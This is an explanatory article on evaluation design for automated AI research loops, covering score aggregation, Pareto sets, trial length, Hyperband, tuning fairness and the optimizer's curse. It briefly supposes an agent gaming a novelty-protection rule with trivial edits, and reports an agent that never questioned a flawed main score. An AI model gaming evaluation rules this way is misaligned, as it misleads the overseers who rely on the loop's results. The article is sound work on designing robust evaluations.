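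| Candidate | Global score | Change in boreal score |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive version | 0.6774 | −0.086 |
| Gentler version | 0.6767 | −0.004 |

The aggressive version scored 0.0007 better than the gentler one, a difference within the evaluation's noise, but it made the boreal predictions much worse. A keep-or-revert rule with no minimum margin would have kept it. In this run, a separate language model examined the regional results and chose the gentler version.

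Averaging makes such losses easy to miss. Suppose a global score is the plain average of 14 regional scores. If two regions lose 0.086 each, a gain of just over 0.014 in each of the other 12 leaves the global score unchanged.

Srinivasan and Paragiri describe this as one clean instance, so it doesn't show how often a global score picks the wrong candidate. Calling the candidate wrong also depends on judging that boreal regions deserve protection. The two versions would be equally good to someone who cared only about the global average.

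Li, Zang and Münchmeyer (2026), in *MadEvolve*, used an automated loop to improve algorithms that reconstruct the early universe from its later state. Their first score averaged accuracy equally over all distance scales. The loop found algorithms that gained a little accuracy at small scales but lost a great deal at large ones, which made them useless for the intended analysis. The team solved the problem by penalising algorithms that fell below a minimum accuracy at large scales.

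### Ways to use several measures

Suppose an incumbent method averages 70 and scores 60 in its worst region, and the loop tests four candidates.

| Candidate | Average | Worst region |
|---|---|---|
| P | 74 | 40 |
| Q | 73 | 59 |
| R | 66 | 68 |
| S | 69 | 58 |

A loop that uses only the average chooses P. If it also reports the other measure, it still chooses P, but a person can see the damage. If it rejects any candidate that costs the worst region more than 2 points, it chooses Q. A Pareto set excludes a candidate only if another is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Here that excludes only S, leaving P, Q, R and the incumbent. A portfolio of objectives might choose any of P, Q or R, depending on what the objectives reward and how similar they are.

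**One score** takes little compute and gives the agent a clear aim. If it is a weighted sum, the weights determine how much gain on one component makes up for a loss on another. In System B's formula, a gain of 0.05 at the third level makes up for a loss of 0.02 at the first. It helps to check before the search whether anyone would accept a few such trades, and whether the score has room to rise well above the incumbent's, which the solve rate at 320 variables did not.

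**Reporting several scores** while optimising one adds little work if the loop already computes them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) recommends it after a search through about 2,500 designs for probes, which are small classifiers applied to a language model's internal activity. The team ran a small search first, looked at measures it was not optimising, and worked out why they lagged behind before starting a larger search. Reporting extra scores helps only if somebody acts on them. Chandran and colleagues found that it only partly helped with System B, where the agent could see the secondary measures but never questioned the main one.

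**Hard limits** stop a loop from trading away something essential. At the Chinese company NetEase, Zhang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *AutoLR*, describe a loop for improving recommendations that has completed 1,586 evaluations. It ranks candidates by a weighted score but discards any candidate that fails the following condition for a protected measure *k*:

*q*ₖ(new value − current value) ≥ −*ε*ₖ

Here *q*ₖ is 1 if higher values are better and −1 if lower values are better, and *ε*ₖ is the largest loss allowed. No gain in the main score can compensate for a larger loss. A candidate that passes but gains slightly too little to replace the incumbent is stored.

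The condition compares each candidate with the current incumbent, so small losses can add up. Ten accepted changes could each lose 0.9*ε*ₖ, for a total loss of 9*ε*ₖ. Measuring losses from a fixed starting point, or setting an absolute minimum, prevents this.

Hard limits can also cause false rejections. The first version of a new direction may break a limit that its tenth version would meet. If the limits conflict, as System B's requirements seemed to, the loop may reject everything it tries. It is safer to enforce most limits when choosing what to deploy, and to let the loop keep developing promising candidates that break them. Limits that protect people or equipment during the experiment are an exception.

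Keeping a Pareto set postpones the choice between measures until the search is over. It also keeps some candidates that no weighted sum would choose. If one specialist scores 10 and 0 on two measures and another scores 0 and 10, a balanced candidate that scores 4 on both has a lower weighted sum than at least one of them whatever the weights are. It stays in the Pareto set because neither specialist beats it on both measures.

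In *MOAE*, Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2026) compared a Pareto search with a search guided by an equally weighted sum, using AI agents that plan trips. The measures were task success, the quality of the agent's working steps, and safety risk. Each search could run an agent seven times per request. The Pareto search had higher task success with all three language models tested. The largest improvement was from 0.643 to 0.726, and with that model the risk also fell, from 0.280 to 0.179. The risk was about the same with the other two models.

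The weighted sum was a weak baseline, however. Running the original agent seven times and choosing the best result also gave higher task success than the weighted-sum search with all three models. Jiang and colleagues tested only one set of weights, and they note that several confidence intervals in their analysis of the search overlap. Removing only the Pareto archive from their method reduced the gain in task success slightly, from 0.096 to 0.087, but cut the gain in the share of runs with valid working steps from 36 to 26 percentage points.

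*GEPA* (2025), a method for improving prompts, keeps every prompt that scores best on at least one task. Across four benchmarks, it improved scores by 12.4 points on average, compared with 6.1 points for always building on the prompt with the best overall score.

A Pareto set grows quickly as designers add measures. If 100 candidates have independent random scores, the set contains on average about 5 of them with two measures, 14 with three and 44 with five, which is too many to narrow the search much. The set can also grow without progress towards the target. In a search for molecules that bind to metals, *La Agente Óptima* (2026) reports that the Pareto set grew from 3 to 17 members while no molecule met both of the electronic requirements. One of the four measures also made almost no difference.

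**A portfolio of objectives** makes most sense when nobody knows which measure is best. The objectives need to fail in different ways, for instance a prediction from small tests, a direct result from a large test and a measure of reliability. Ten versions of the same prediction take more computation and add very little information. If an expert already has a good objective, the 3-SAT study gives no clear reason to replace it with a consensus, but it does give a reason to run the search more than once.

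Recording why each candidate won or lost helps whichever method a loop uses. *Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems* (2026) proposes an "objective ledger" that lists the aims, the evidence for each, the trade-offs between them and the rule that settled any conflict. Srinivasan and Paragiri use a similar record for serious candidates. It has separate labels for candidates that win on the score but fail in important regions, those that repair some regions but damage others, and those whose failure rules out a direction. Someone who later changes a weight or relaxes a limit can use such a record to find the rejected candidates that would have passed under the new rule.

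## Setting the length and scale of each trial

Even with a well-chosen score, an evaluator can pick the wrong method if its trials are too short or too small. Fidelity is how closely a trial resembles the full test in scale, duration and data. Lower fidelity allows more trials. Eight hours on one processor is enough for 96 five-minute runs but only four two-hour runs. But short runs favour methods that start fast. Direction B also lost to direction A because of a slow start, but that was over the first few trials, whereas here the slow start happens within a single training run.

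### Short-horizon bias

A neural network learns in many small steps. Each step uses a small batch of data to estimate which change to the network would reduce the loss (the error that training is meant to minimise). The learning rate sets the size of the change. A high rate makes fast progress, but because the estimates are noisy, it also keeps the network moving around good settings without settling on them. Engineers therefore usually start with a high rate and lower it later.

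Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, show that choosing the rate by its results over a short run lowers it too early. Their main example is a bowl-shaped loss with noise:

Expected loss = ½ Σ *h*ᵢ(*A*ᵢ + *σ*ᵢ²)

Here *A*ᵢ is the average squared distance from the bottom of the bowl in direction *i*, *h*ᵢ is the steepness in that direction and *σ*ᵢ² is the noise. In the simplest kind of training, one step with learning rate *α* changes *A*ᵢ to

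(1 − *αh*ᵢ)²*A*ᵢ + *α*²*h*ᵢ²*σ*ᵢ²

The first term shrinks as the network moves towards the bottom, and the second is the jitter that the step adds. Putting this into the loss and setting the derivative to zero gives the best rate for someone who looks only one step ahead:

*α* = Σ *h*ᵢ²*A*ᵢ / Σ *h*ᵢ³(*A*ᵢ + *σ*ᵢ²)

Steep directions dominate both sums because of the powers of *h*. Once the network is near the bottom in those directions, the formula gives a low rate, even if the network is still far from the bottom in the shallow ones.

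As an invented example, take one direction with a steepness of 1 and another with a steepness of 0.0001. Each contributes 50 to the loss at the start, and the noise *σ*² is 1/*h*, as in Wu and colleagues' experiment. The one-step rule starts with a rate of about 1, which removes nearly all the loss in the steep direction at once, then lowers the rate to about 0.02 within 200 steps. Keeping the rate at 1 leaves jitter that adds 0.5 to the loss, so this looks like the worse choice for about the first 50 steps. But after 10,000 steps, the constant rate has brought the loss down to about 7, while the one-step rule is still at about 48. (These figures leave out a constant amount of noise that no rate can remove.)

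Wu and colleagues ran a version with 1,000 directions for 250 steps. The final loss was 63.86 with the one-step rule, 42.19 with the best fixed settings and 4.25 with a schedule optimised for the whole run. That schedule kept the learning rate high for about 50 steps, during which the loss in the steepest directions hardly fell. The bias arises only with both noise and unequal steepness, which are both present in most neural network training.

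The effect also appeared in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. After 20,000 steps, training loss was more than a thousand times as high with a schedule optimised for 100 steps as with one optimised for 20,000. The differences in the network's error rate were less drastic.

### Successive halving by hand

Many tuning systems save compute by stopping weak candidates early. *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (Jamieson and Talwalkar, 2016) applies a method called successive halving to tuning. All candidates get a short trial, the better half get one twice as long, and so on until one is left.

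Suppose there are 16 candidates. After one hour of training, fifteen of them score 68, 67, 66 and so on down to 54, and each gains 2 points whenever its training time doubles. The other candidate, S, scores 60.5 after one hour but gains 5 points with each doubling.

| Hours of training | Best ordinary candidate | S | Rank of S among all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 | 60.5 | 9 |
| 2 | 70 | 65.5 | 6 |
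| 4 | 72 | 70.5 | 3 |
| 8 | 74 | 75.5 | 1 |
| 16 | 76 | 80.5 | 1 |

After the first hour, the top eight candidates advance. The lowest of them scores 61, so S is eliminated by half a point. Eight candidates then train for two hours, four for four hours, two for eight hours and one for 16 hours. Each round takes 16 hours of computing. The total is 80 hours, compared with 256 for testing every candidate in full. The winner scores 76, which is 4.5 points less than S would have scored.

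If the first round had lasted two hours, S would have survived every cut and won, and the trials would have taken 128 hours in total. But nobody knows in advance how long the first round needs to be.

### Hyperband and its cost

Hyperband (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2018) deals with this by running successive halving several times with different starting trial lengths. Each run is called a bracket. Some brackets start many candidates on short trials, while others start a few on long trials. With a maximum of 16 hours per trial, the standard formula gives five brackets.

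| Starting candidates | Hours in first round | Candidates in each round | Total computing hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 16, 8, 4, 2, 1 | 80 |
| 10 | 2 | 10, 5, 2, 1 | 72 |
| 7 | 4 | 7, 3, 1 | 68 |
| 5 | 8 | 5, 2 | 72 |
| 5 | 16 | 5 | 80 |

Each bracket draws new candidates. In the two brackets with the longest minimum trials, every trial lasts at least eight hours, which is long enough for a candidate like S to beat any ordinary one. These two brackets start ten candidates between them, so if one in 16 candidates is like S, there is a 48% chance that they include at least one.

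All five brackets take 372 hours, more than four and a half times as long as the first bracket alone. If early scores are reliable, most of the extra computing would be better used to test more candidates in the impatient bracket. Testing a fixed list of 16 candidates in full would take less computing than Hyperband and would never miss S. Hyperband is more useful when the supply of candidates is large. Here it starts 43, which would take 688 hours to test in full.

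The number of brackets grows with the range of trial lengths. A range from five minutes to a week would need 11 brackets if each round kept half of the candidates, or seven if each round kept a third. Hyperband also can't help a method that would overtake the others only after the longest trial ends.

### Cheap tests in research loops

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models evolve programs, has a similar structure, which Novikov and colleagues (2025) call an evaluation cascade. The user supplies tests of increasing difficulty, and a program moves on to the next test only if it has done well enough on the earlier ones. This is a sensible way to catch programs that crash or give wrong answers. It is riskier when the early tests measure performance, because a program that is slow on small problems may be the fastest on large ones.

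The 3-SAT search by Zhang and colleagues used this kind of cascade. The loop first ran every new solver on a set of small tests. Only solvers with a consensus score below 0.5 (lower is better) went on to the medium tests, and only those below 0.1 went on to the large ones. A new solver therefore had to rank close to the top of the archive to be tested on large problems.

*AutoResearch-RL* (2026) describes a loop that stops unpromising training runs early, which makes it up to 2.4 times as sample-efficient. The designers of such a loop would have to let some of the unpromising runs finish to find out how many good methods it discards.

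### How well small models rank datasets

The most thorough tests of whether small experiments predict larger ones come from research on training data. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai et al., 2025) trained language models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns), on 25 datasets. Across all pairs of datasets, the one that was better for a 150-million-parameter model was also better for the largest model about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

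That is good enough to narrow a long list, but about 60 of the 300 pairs were in the wrong order. Some of these errors are noise, since repeated runs of the largest model on the same data could differ by 2 percentage points. Others probably occur because one dataset overtakes another as models grow.

Extrapolation should in principle predict when datasets will change rank as models grow, but none of the eight methods that Magnusson and colleagues tried led to better decisions than ranking the datasets at one model size with the same computing budget. Changing the measure helped more on two programming benchmarks. Small models got so few answers right on these that their accuracy was almost useless for choosing data, but the probability they gave to the correct answer put about 80% of pairs of datasets in the right order. The change made little difference on two mathematics benchmarks.

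Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, object to comparing datasets under the same training settings. Engineers tune a large model's settings to its data, so the dataset that wins under one fixed setting may not be the best after tuning. In one test, a small increase in the learning rate reversed the ranking of a well-known dataset and a version with more of its duplicates removed.

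They explain the reversal with an approximation. One training step with learning rate *η* changes the loss on test data by about

−*ηa* + ½*η*²*b*

where *a* measures how well the training data points the model in the right direction and *b* measures the effect of curvature. At very low rates, the dataset with the larger *a* wins. At ordinary rates, the second term can reverse the order.

Wang and colleagues therefore suggest training the small models at a very low learning rate, about 10 to 100 times lower than usual, which makes the models worse but the comparison between datasets more reliable. They compared 23 datasets on small models and on a larger model tuned separately for each dataset. The rank correlation between the small and larger models' results was below 0.75 at standard rates, but rose above 0.92 for all three kinds of small model at rates below 0.0001.

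The one-step formula doesn't explain why the ranking at low learning rates should be the right one. With the best learning rate for each dataset, the loss falls by *a*²/(2*b*), so a dataset with a smaller *a* can still reduce the loss more. The support for the method comes from the experiments and a proof for a simplified type of network. The experiments compared only datasets, so a loop that compares architectures or optimisers can't assume the same method will work.

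### Gains that grow with scale

A small test can also pick the right method but greatly underestimate its advantage. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with LSTMs, the networks they replaced in language modelling. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. Extrapolating the two trends gives a factor of about 77 at 2017 compute budgets, and 352 at 2023 budgets for an early version of the transformer.

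Most other improvements tested, such as new activation functions and ways of encoding word order, gave about the same benefit at every model size. Individually, most reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. A loop can probably judge such changes with small models, but a small test would understate the value of a change like the transformer.

Their other example of a gain that grows with scale is a rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. Researchers at OpenAI proposed one rule in 2020, and a DeepMind team replaced it in 2022 with one that favours more data. Later work traced the earlier rule's error partly to the small size of the original experiments. The two rules are about equally efficient at that size and differ in efficiency only at larger scales.

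The large factors depend on extrapolation, since the biggest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters. By contrast, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted statistical models to past results and found that changes in how performance scales had contributed very little to progress. Gundlach and colleagues also found the transformer ahead at every size they tested, so even their smallest test would have selected it. They suggest that some methods may lose at small scale and win at large scale. The vision transformer does so, at least when scale means the amount of training data.

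*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests another reason why past improvements favoured large models, which is that researchers developed methods to suit growing computing budgets. If so, a loop that limits every trial to five minutes may mostly discover methods that work well in short runs.

### What has transferred from automated loops

The best-known result from autoresearch did transfer to a larger model. Fortune (2026) reports that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that improved the training of a small language model. Together, the changes made training a larger model 11% faster. According to gu-log's blog post *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the small model had 12 layers and the larger one 24, and the time needed to match the older model GPT-2 fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

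This is encouraging, but the 11% is a total, so a few of the changes could have been useless or harmful in the larger model. It also reflects only the changes the agent kept. Some of the roughly 680 it rejected might have helped the larger model, and finding them would have required testing them there. The project's leaderboard guards against the opposite mistake, keeping changes that don't carry over to other model sizes. Its rules, as reproduced on Mintlify, require an improvement to work at several model depths.

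*What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (Wijaya, 2026) adapted Karpathy's loop to models of molecules written as text. Before relying on five-minute runs, Wijaya tested that limit by training 20 randomly chosen architectures for both five minutes and two hours. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.54, which corresponds to about 70% of pairs in the right order if the scores are roughly normal. Wijaya concludes that five minutes is enough to detect large improvements but not to rank similar designs. A keep-or-revert rule with no minimum margin depends on ranking similar designs correctly.

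Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, saw settings reverse when the task grew. Their agent used a keep-or-revert rule to improve an image classifier in a project lasting about ten weeks. Partway through, the researchers moved the project from a dataset with 10 classes to one with 100, and from a model with 5.8 million parameters to one with 22 million.

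| Change to the training | Effect in the smaller setting | Effect in the larger setting |
|---|---|---|
| Blending pairs of training images (mixup) | −0.68 points | +0.77 points |
| Softening the target labels | −0.13 points | +0.30 points |
| No longer skipping random layers during training | +0.46 points | −0.60 points |

The agent carried its old settings into the new task and rechecked them only because the researchers told it to retune. Safdar and Saadeldin recommend recording the conditions under which each finding held and retesting the most important findings when those conditions change. Their study doesn't separate the effects of the new data and the larger model, and the smallest differences may be noise.

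Small-scale work can also produce ideas that are useful in much larger models. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) analysed a public contest to train a model with 124 million parameters as fast as possible. An early entry introduced Muon, a new optimiser (the rule that turns error estimates into changes to the network), which developers later used to train the far larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. But METR warns that the public record contains only the ideas that worked, and that what matters at 124 million parameters may be very different from what matters at more than 100 billion.

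### Tolerating early failure in human science

Economists have studied a similar problem with people. Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, models an employer who wants a worker to try a new method. Suppose the work lasts two periods and the familiar method succeeds half the time. The new method has a 40% chance of being good. It succeeds 90% of the time if it is good and 10% of the time if it isn't.

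A worker who tries the new method has a 42% chance of success in the first period, so a worker paid only for early success will prefer the familiar method. But the worker can keep the new method if it succeeds and go back to the familiar one if it fails, which raises the chance of success in the second period to 62%. Over both periods, trying the new method first gives 1.04 successes on average, compared with 1.00 for staying with the familiar method.

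Manso proves that the best contract for encouraging exploration tolerates or even rewards early failure and pays well for long-term success. The later reward matters because tolerance alone would also benefit a worker who did nothing. A keep-or-revert rule is more like a contract that pays only for success in the first period.

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) looked for this effect among biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder, supported scientists for five years, usually renewed the support at least once and let them change direction. A typical grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) lasted about three years, paid for a defined project and was harder to renew after a failure. The study compared Howard Hughes investigators with NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career awards, before and after the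 Howard Hughes appointments. It gave more weight to the scientists with the most similar records.

The comparison suggested that the Howard Hughes investigators published 39% more papers than they otherwise would have, and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also had 35% more flops, meaning papers cited less than the scientist's least-cited earlier work. So flops rose roughly in line with total output, while top-1% papers rose much faster.

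It is hard to know how much of this came from tolerating failure. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute chose scientists it expected to do well, perhaps because of promise that didn't show up in their publication records, and weighting by past record can't correct for that. The appointment also brought prestige and more generous funding. The study makes it plausible that longer horizons help exploration, but it doesn't show how much longer a loop's trials should be.

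### Choosing a trial length

One option is to **test at several scales and extrapolate**. In the 16-candidate example, scores after half an hour and one hour are enough to predict that S will reach 80.5 after 16 hours and the best ordinary candidate 76. But the prediction is five times the one-hour score minus four times the half-hour score, so it magnifies errors. If each score has random noise with a standard deviation of 1 point, the prediction has a standard deviation of 6.4 points, which is more than the difference between the two candidates. Using scores after one and four hours reduces the prediction's standard deviation to 2.2 points, but takes five hours of computing per candidate instead of one and a half. These magnified errors may partly explain why extrapolation did no better than simple ranking in DataDecide.

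Agents could also learn to extrapolate. *AutoLLMResearch* (2026) trains them on experiments that need little compute and tests them on ones that need much more. In one case, an agent had learned how the best learning rate changes with model size and used the trend to choose a rate for a model with 536 million parameters.

An option that needs less computing is to **reserve some of it for slow starters**. In the same example, giving a full 16-hour run to one of the eight candidates dropped after the first round would add 20% to the computing used. Picking that candidate at random would find S one time in eight. Picking the one that had improved most since the half-hour mark would find S every time if the scores had no noise, because S gained 5 points and the others gained 2.

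How the loop scores an unfinished run matters. Wu and colleagues found that higher learning rates looked much better if training ended with 50 extra steps at a falling rate. Without such a cool-down, an evaluator may drop a method only because its learning rate is still high.

Before relying on a quick test, a designer can measure how well its results agree with those of the full test, as Wijaya did. Running 20 architectures for two hours each took 40 hours, as much computing as 480 five-minute trials, but a sample that small still gives a 95% confidence interval for the correlation of roughly 0.1 to 0.8. The sample should include unfamiliar designs as well as variants of the incumbent, because a test can rank the variants well and still be wrong about a new direction. If the agreement is weak, the quick test can still remove candidates that fail badly, but the loop should use longer runs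 to decide between those with similar scores.

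## Comparing a new method with a tuned incumbent

An incumbent may lead because it is the better method, because people have spent longer fitting settings, code and hardware to it, or because its best score was lucky. Extra tuning does improve the incumbent, but the same work might have improved the challenger just as much. A lucky score doesn't reflect any real improvement. An evaluator can correct for unequal tuning by tuning both methods to a similar extent, and for luck by running both again.

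### The hardware lottery

Some of an incumbent's advantage arises long before the loop starts. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) describes research ideas that win because they suit the available hardware and software rather than because they are better than the alternatives.

Hooker's main example is deep neural networks. Most of the necessary algorithms existed by 1989, but most researchers did not see deep networks as promising until decades later. Hooker attributes the delay largely to ordinary processors, which were slow at the matrix multiplications these networks need. Deep networks became practical when researchers repurposed graphics processors (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 processor cores for a network that classified cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

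Hooker notes that it is hard to know how an idea would have done on different hardware. Larger datasets also appeared in the 2000s, so hardware probably doesn't explain the whole delay. Capsule networks, an alternative design for image recognition, may be a more recent example of the same effect, since they run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on GPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) also suggests that chips designed for transformers could lead researchers to neglect text diffusion, another way to generate text.

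When each trial has a time limit, the score depends partly on how fast the method's code runs on the hardware. Suppose a new kind of layer needs half as many training steps as the incumbent, but its unoptimised code takes three times as long per step. It needs 1.5 times as long overall and loses. If the evaluator also records progress per step, the researchers can see that faster code might reverse the result. They may still be right to reject the layer if they need a model next month and nobody has time to write that code.

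### New bodies with old controllers

A new design can also fail because the loop tests it with settings that suit the old one. *Scalable Co-Optimization of Morphology and Control in Embodied Machines* (Cheney, Bongard and colleagues, 2017) studied this problem with simulated soft robots. An evolutionary algorithm changed either a robot's body or the controller that timed its muscles, then measured how far the robot travelled.

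In one thought experiment, a four-legged robot's controller swings each leg with just enough force to take a step. Longer legs would allow longer strides, but the old controller applies too little force to move them properly. The longer-legged robot therefore does worse than its parent, and an ordinary algorithm discards it before the controller can adapt.

Cheney and colleagues recorded how many generations had passed since each robot's body last changed. The search eliminated a robot only if another one travelled farther and had had no more time to adapt to its own body. This protected new designs from older ones while still allowing a new design to eliminate an older one that it outperformed. They had considered giving each new body a fixed number of generations to adapt, but decided against it because the right number depends on the robot and the task, and changes during the search.

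| What the algorithm protected | Average distance of the best robot | New bodies that started worse than their parent and later overtook it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.7 | 1.4 per run |
| New controllers | 22.0 | 1.3 per run |
| New bodies | 32.0 | 76.7 per run |

The distances are in voxels, the small cubes that make up a robot, and each row is an average of 30 runs. Protecting new controllers also adds variety to the population but made no significant difference, which suggests that new bodies benefited from the time to adapt and not just from the extra variety.

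In a research loop, the body corresponds to a new architecture and the controller to settings such as the learning rate. A loop could compare the new method's score after ten tuning trials with the incumbent's score after its own first ten. This needs no extra computing if the loop has kept the incumbent's early scores.

But protection takes many trials. Each run by Cheney and colleagues tested 25 new robots per generation for 5,000 generations, while Karpathy's loop manages about 100 trials a night. A loop as small as Karpathy's can protect only a few directions at a time. It also needs a rule about what counts as new, or an agent could renew the protection with trivial edits. In a harder version of the robot task, the average distance was 17.2 voxels when every change to the body renewed protection, and 31.3 when protection was renewed only if more than 20% of the voxels changed.

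### Newcomers that beat a weak baseline

The opposite mistake is to tune the challenger carefully and compare it with a poorly tuned incumbent. Research on optimisers shows how large the resulting error can be. AdamW has long been the standard optimiser for training language models, and many papers have claimed that a new optimiser is 1.4 to 2 times as fast.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested these claims in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* by tuning AdamW and ten alternatives separately. For each optimiser, they varied one setting at a time, kept a new value only if it reduced the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change met that threshold. They measured speed by how much training data AdamW would need to match each alternative.

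No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as tuned AdamW. For models with 1.2 billion parameters, the best were only about 1.1 times as fast. Much of the claimed advantage came from comparisons with a poorly tuned AdamW. Several papers had copied AdamW's settings from the recipe for GPT-3, and changing the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model.

An automated loop can easily make the same mistake. An agent that introduces a new optimiser may try five learning rates for it and keep the best, but leave the old optimiser at its original learning rate. If the new optimiser scores higher, the loop will record the gain as an effect of the optimiser, even though it may have come from the learning rate.

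Using identical settings for both methods can still make the comparison unfair, because the best settings may differ. Wen and colleagues found that the best weight decay, a setting that keeps a network's parameters small, was about 0.6 for an optimiser called Lion and 0.1 for AdamW. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a review of optimisers, warns that an untuned AdamW makes a new optimiser look better than it is, and that using AdamW's settings can put the new optimiser at a disadvantage.

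The study supports a smaller claim for the new optimisers, but the fastest ones still beat AdamW at every size tested. Wen and colleagues' fitted curves predict that Muon, one of the fastest, would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. That is a long extrapolation from 1.2 billion, however, and the developers of Kimi K2, a much larger model, used a variant of Muon.

### Gains that are only retuning

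Loops that evolve programs also mix new ideas with better settings. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) presents EvoTrace, a dataset of 121 runs of four such systems on 16 mathematical and programming tasks. Tuning numerical settings was the most common kind of edit, but the odds of improving the score were about 1.55 times as high for changes to a program's architecture as for other edits.

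To separate the two sources of progress, the team took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical tasks, held their structure fixed and tuned only the numbers in them. For a program structure *s* with adjustable numbers *θ*, the tuning gap is

final best score of the run − max over *θ* of *f*(*s*(*θ*))

where *f* is the evaluator's score. A large positive gap suggests that the later part of the run found a better structure. A gap of zero or less means that tuning the earlier program would have done as well.

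Nobody can try every value of *θ*, so the team estimated the maximum with 24 evaluations chosen by an automatic tuning method. Tuning improved 22 of 36 programs. The team compared 15 tuned programs with the final best score of the run each came from, and 13 matched or beat it. In one case, the full run of 100 iterations reached 0.521, while tuning a program from the middle of that run gave 0.886.

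These results come from a few comparisons on mathematical tasks with quick evaluations, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. Even so, before attributing a gain to a new structure, a loop can run a couple of dozen trials to tune the old one. Tuning the new program as well can prevent the loop from rejecting a good structure, because a well-structured program with poorly chosen numbers looks just like a bad program until someone tunes it.

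### Equal tuning budgets

A simple model shows why the number of tuning trials matters. Suppose that a method's score under randomly chosen settings follows a normal distribution with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, and that there is no measurement noise. After *k* tries, its expected best score is

*m* + *s* × *c*(*k*)

where *c*(*k*) is the expected maximum of *k* draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0 for one try, about 1.2 for five and 2.5 for 100. If two methods have the same *m* and *s*, but the incumbent has had 100 tries and the challenger one, the incumbent leads by 2.5*s*. With equal numbers of tries, the expected lead is zero, as it should be.

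*Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026) gave every optimiser an equal tuning budget of 100 trials on two of its four datasets and 50 on the other two. Each trial was limited to a fifth of the full training budget. The researchers then retrained each winning configuration in full with three random seeds and reported only these final results. The study took about 1,400 GPU-hours.

Equal budgets can still be unfair if one method depends more on its settings than the other. In the next table, method A has *m* = 0 and *s* = 1. Method B is worse on average but more sensitive to its settings, with *m* = −3 and *s* = 3.

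| Tuning trials for each method | Expected best score of A | Expected best score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | −3.0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

Method A wins when each method gets five tuning trials, and method B wins when each gets 20. Both comparisons give the methods equal budgets, so the evaluator has to choose a budget close to the amount of tuning the method will get in use. Reporting each method's best score at several budgets is more informative.

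The range of settings searched can also favour the incumbent. Kron, another optimiser in Wen and colleagues' study, needed a weight decay of about 0.5 to beat AdamW. A search limited to values near the usual 0.1 would have missed this, however many trials it ran. The incumbent's starting settings may also come from years of work by other people, which nobody counts as part of its tuning budget. If the challenger's trials take three times as long, the designer must decide whether to give both methods the same number of trials or the same amount of computing.

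Carefully tuned benchmarks can still rank optimisers differently. Wen and colleagues describe a similar benchmark by another team, in which Muon did worse than two optimisers that modify AdamW's approach. They attribute the difference from their own results largely to batch size. Their hardware worked efficiently only with large batches, while the other team used fewer chips and smaller batches in its most thorough experiments, so each ranking may be right for the hardware used.

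Tuning both methods equally is appropriate when deciding which direction to develop. Someone who has to deploy a method now should instead compare the best available version of each, including all the work that has gone into the incumbent.

### The incumbent's lucky score

Suppose a loop tests 100 candidates that all have a true quality of 0, and each score includes independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the 100 scores is about 2.5 on average. Keep-or-revert stores this as the incumbent's score and never measures the incumbent again.

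Now a challenger arrives whose true quality is 1. If *Z* is a standard normal variable, the challenger's chance of winning a single trial is

P(1 + *Z* > 2.5) = P(*Z* > 1.5) ≈ 7%

Suppose instead that the loop runs both methods four more times and compares only the new averages. Each average has a standard deviation of 1/√4 = 0.5, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of √(0.25 + 0.25) ≈ 0.71. The challenger's chance of winning is then

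P(1 + 0.71*Z* > 0) = P(*Z* > −1.41) ≈ 92%

Even one fresh run of each method would give the challenger a 76% chance of winning, but the loop must rerun the incumbent too. If it compares the average of four challenger runs with the incumbent's stored score of 2.5, the challenger's chance falls to about 0.1%, because averaging makes the lucky score it would need less likely.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect, an example of regressional Goodhart, in business decisions. When three options are equally good, the value of the one that looks best is overestimated by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the noise. The overestimate is smaller when the options really differ. If their true values are one standard deviation apart, it averages 0.54, according to a later correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007) that replaced the original figure of 0.22.

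*Local Performance of the (1 + 1)-ES in a Noisy Environment* (Arnold and Beyer, 2001) analyses an algorithm that works almost exactly like keep-or-revert. One parent produces one randomly altered offspring, and whichever scores better survives. If the algorithm never measures the parent again, the parent's score becomes systematically too high, so fewer offspring replace it and the search can stagnate for long periods.

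Yet in their model this version made more progress per generation than one that remeasured the parent each time. The average change made things worse, so the inflated score also blocked many harmful changes that would otherwise have been accepted by luck. Their model covers small random changes on a smooth, bowl-shaped problem, so it is weak evidence about a challenger from a completely different direction. But it shows that remeasuring can make a loop worse if the loop still accepts every apparent gain.

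### How high to set the bar

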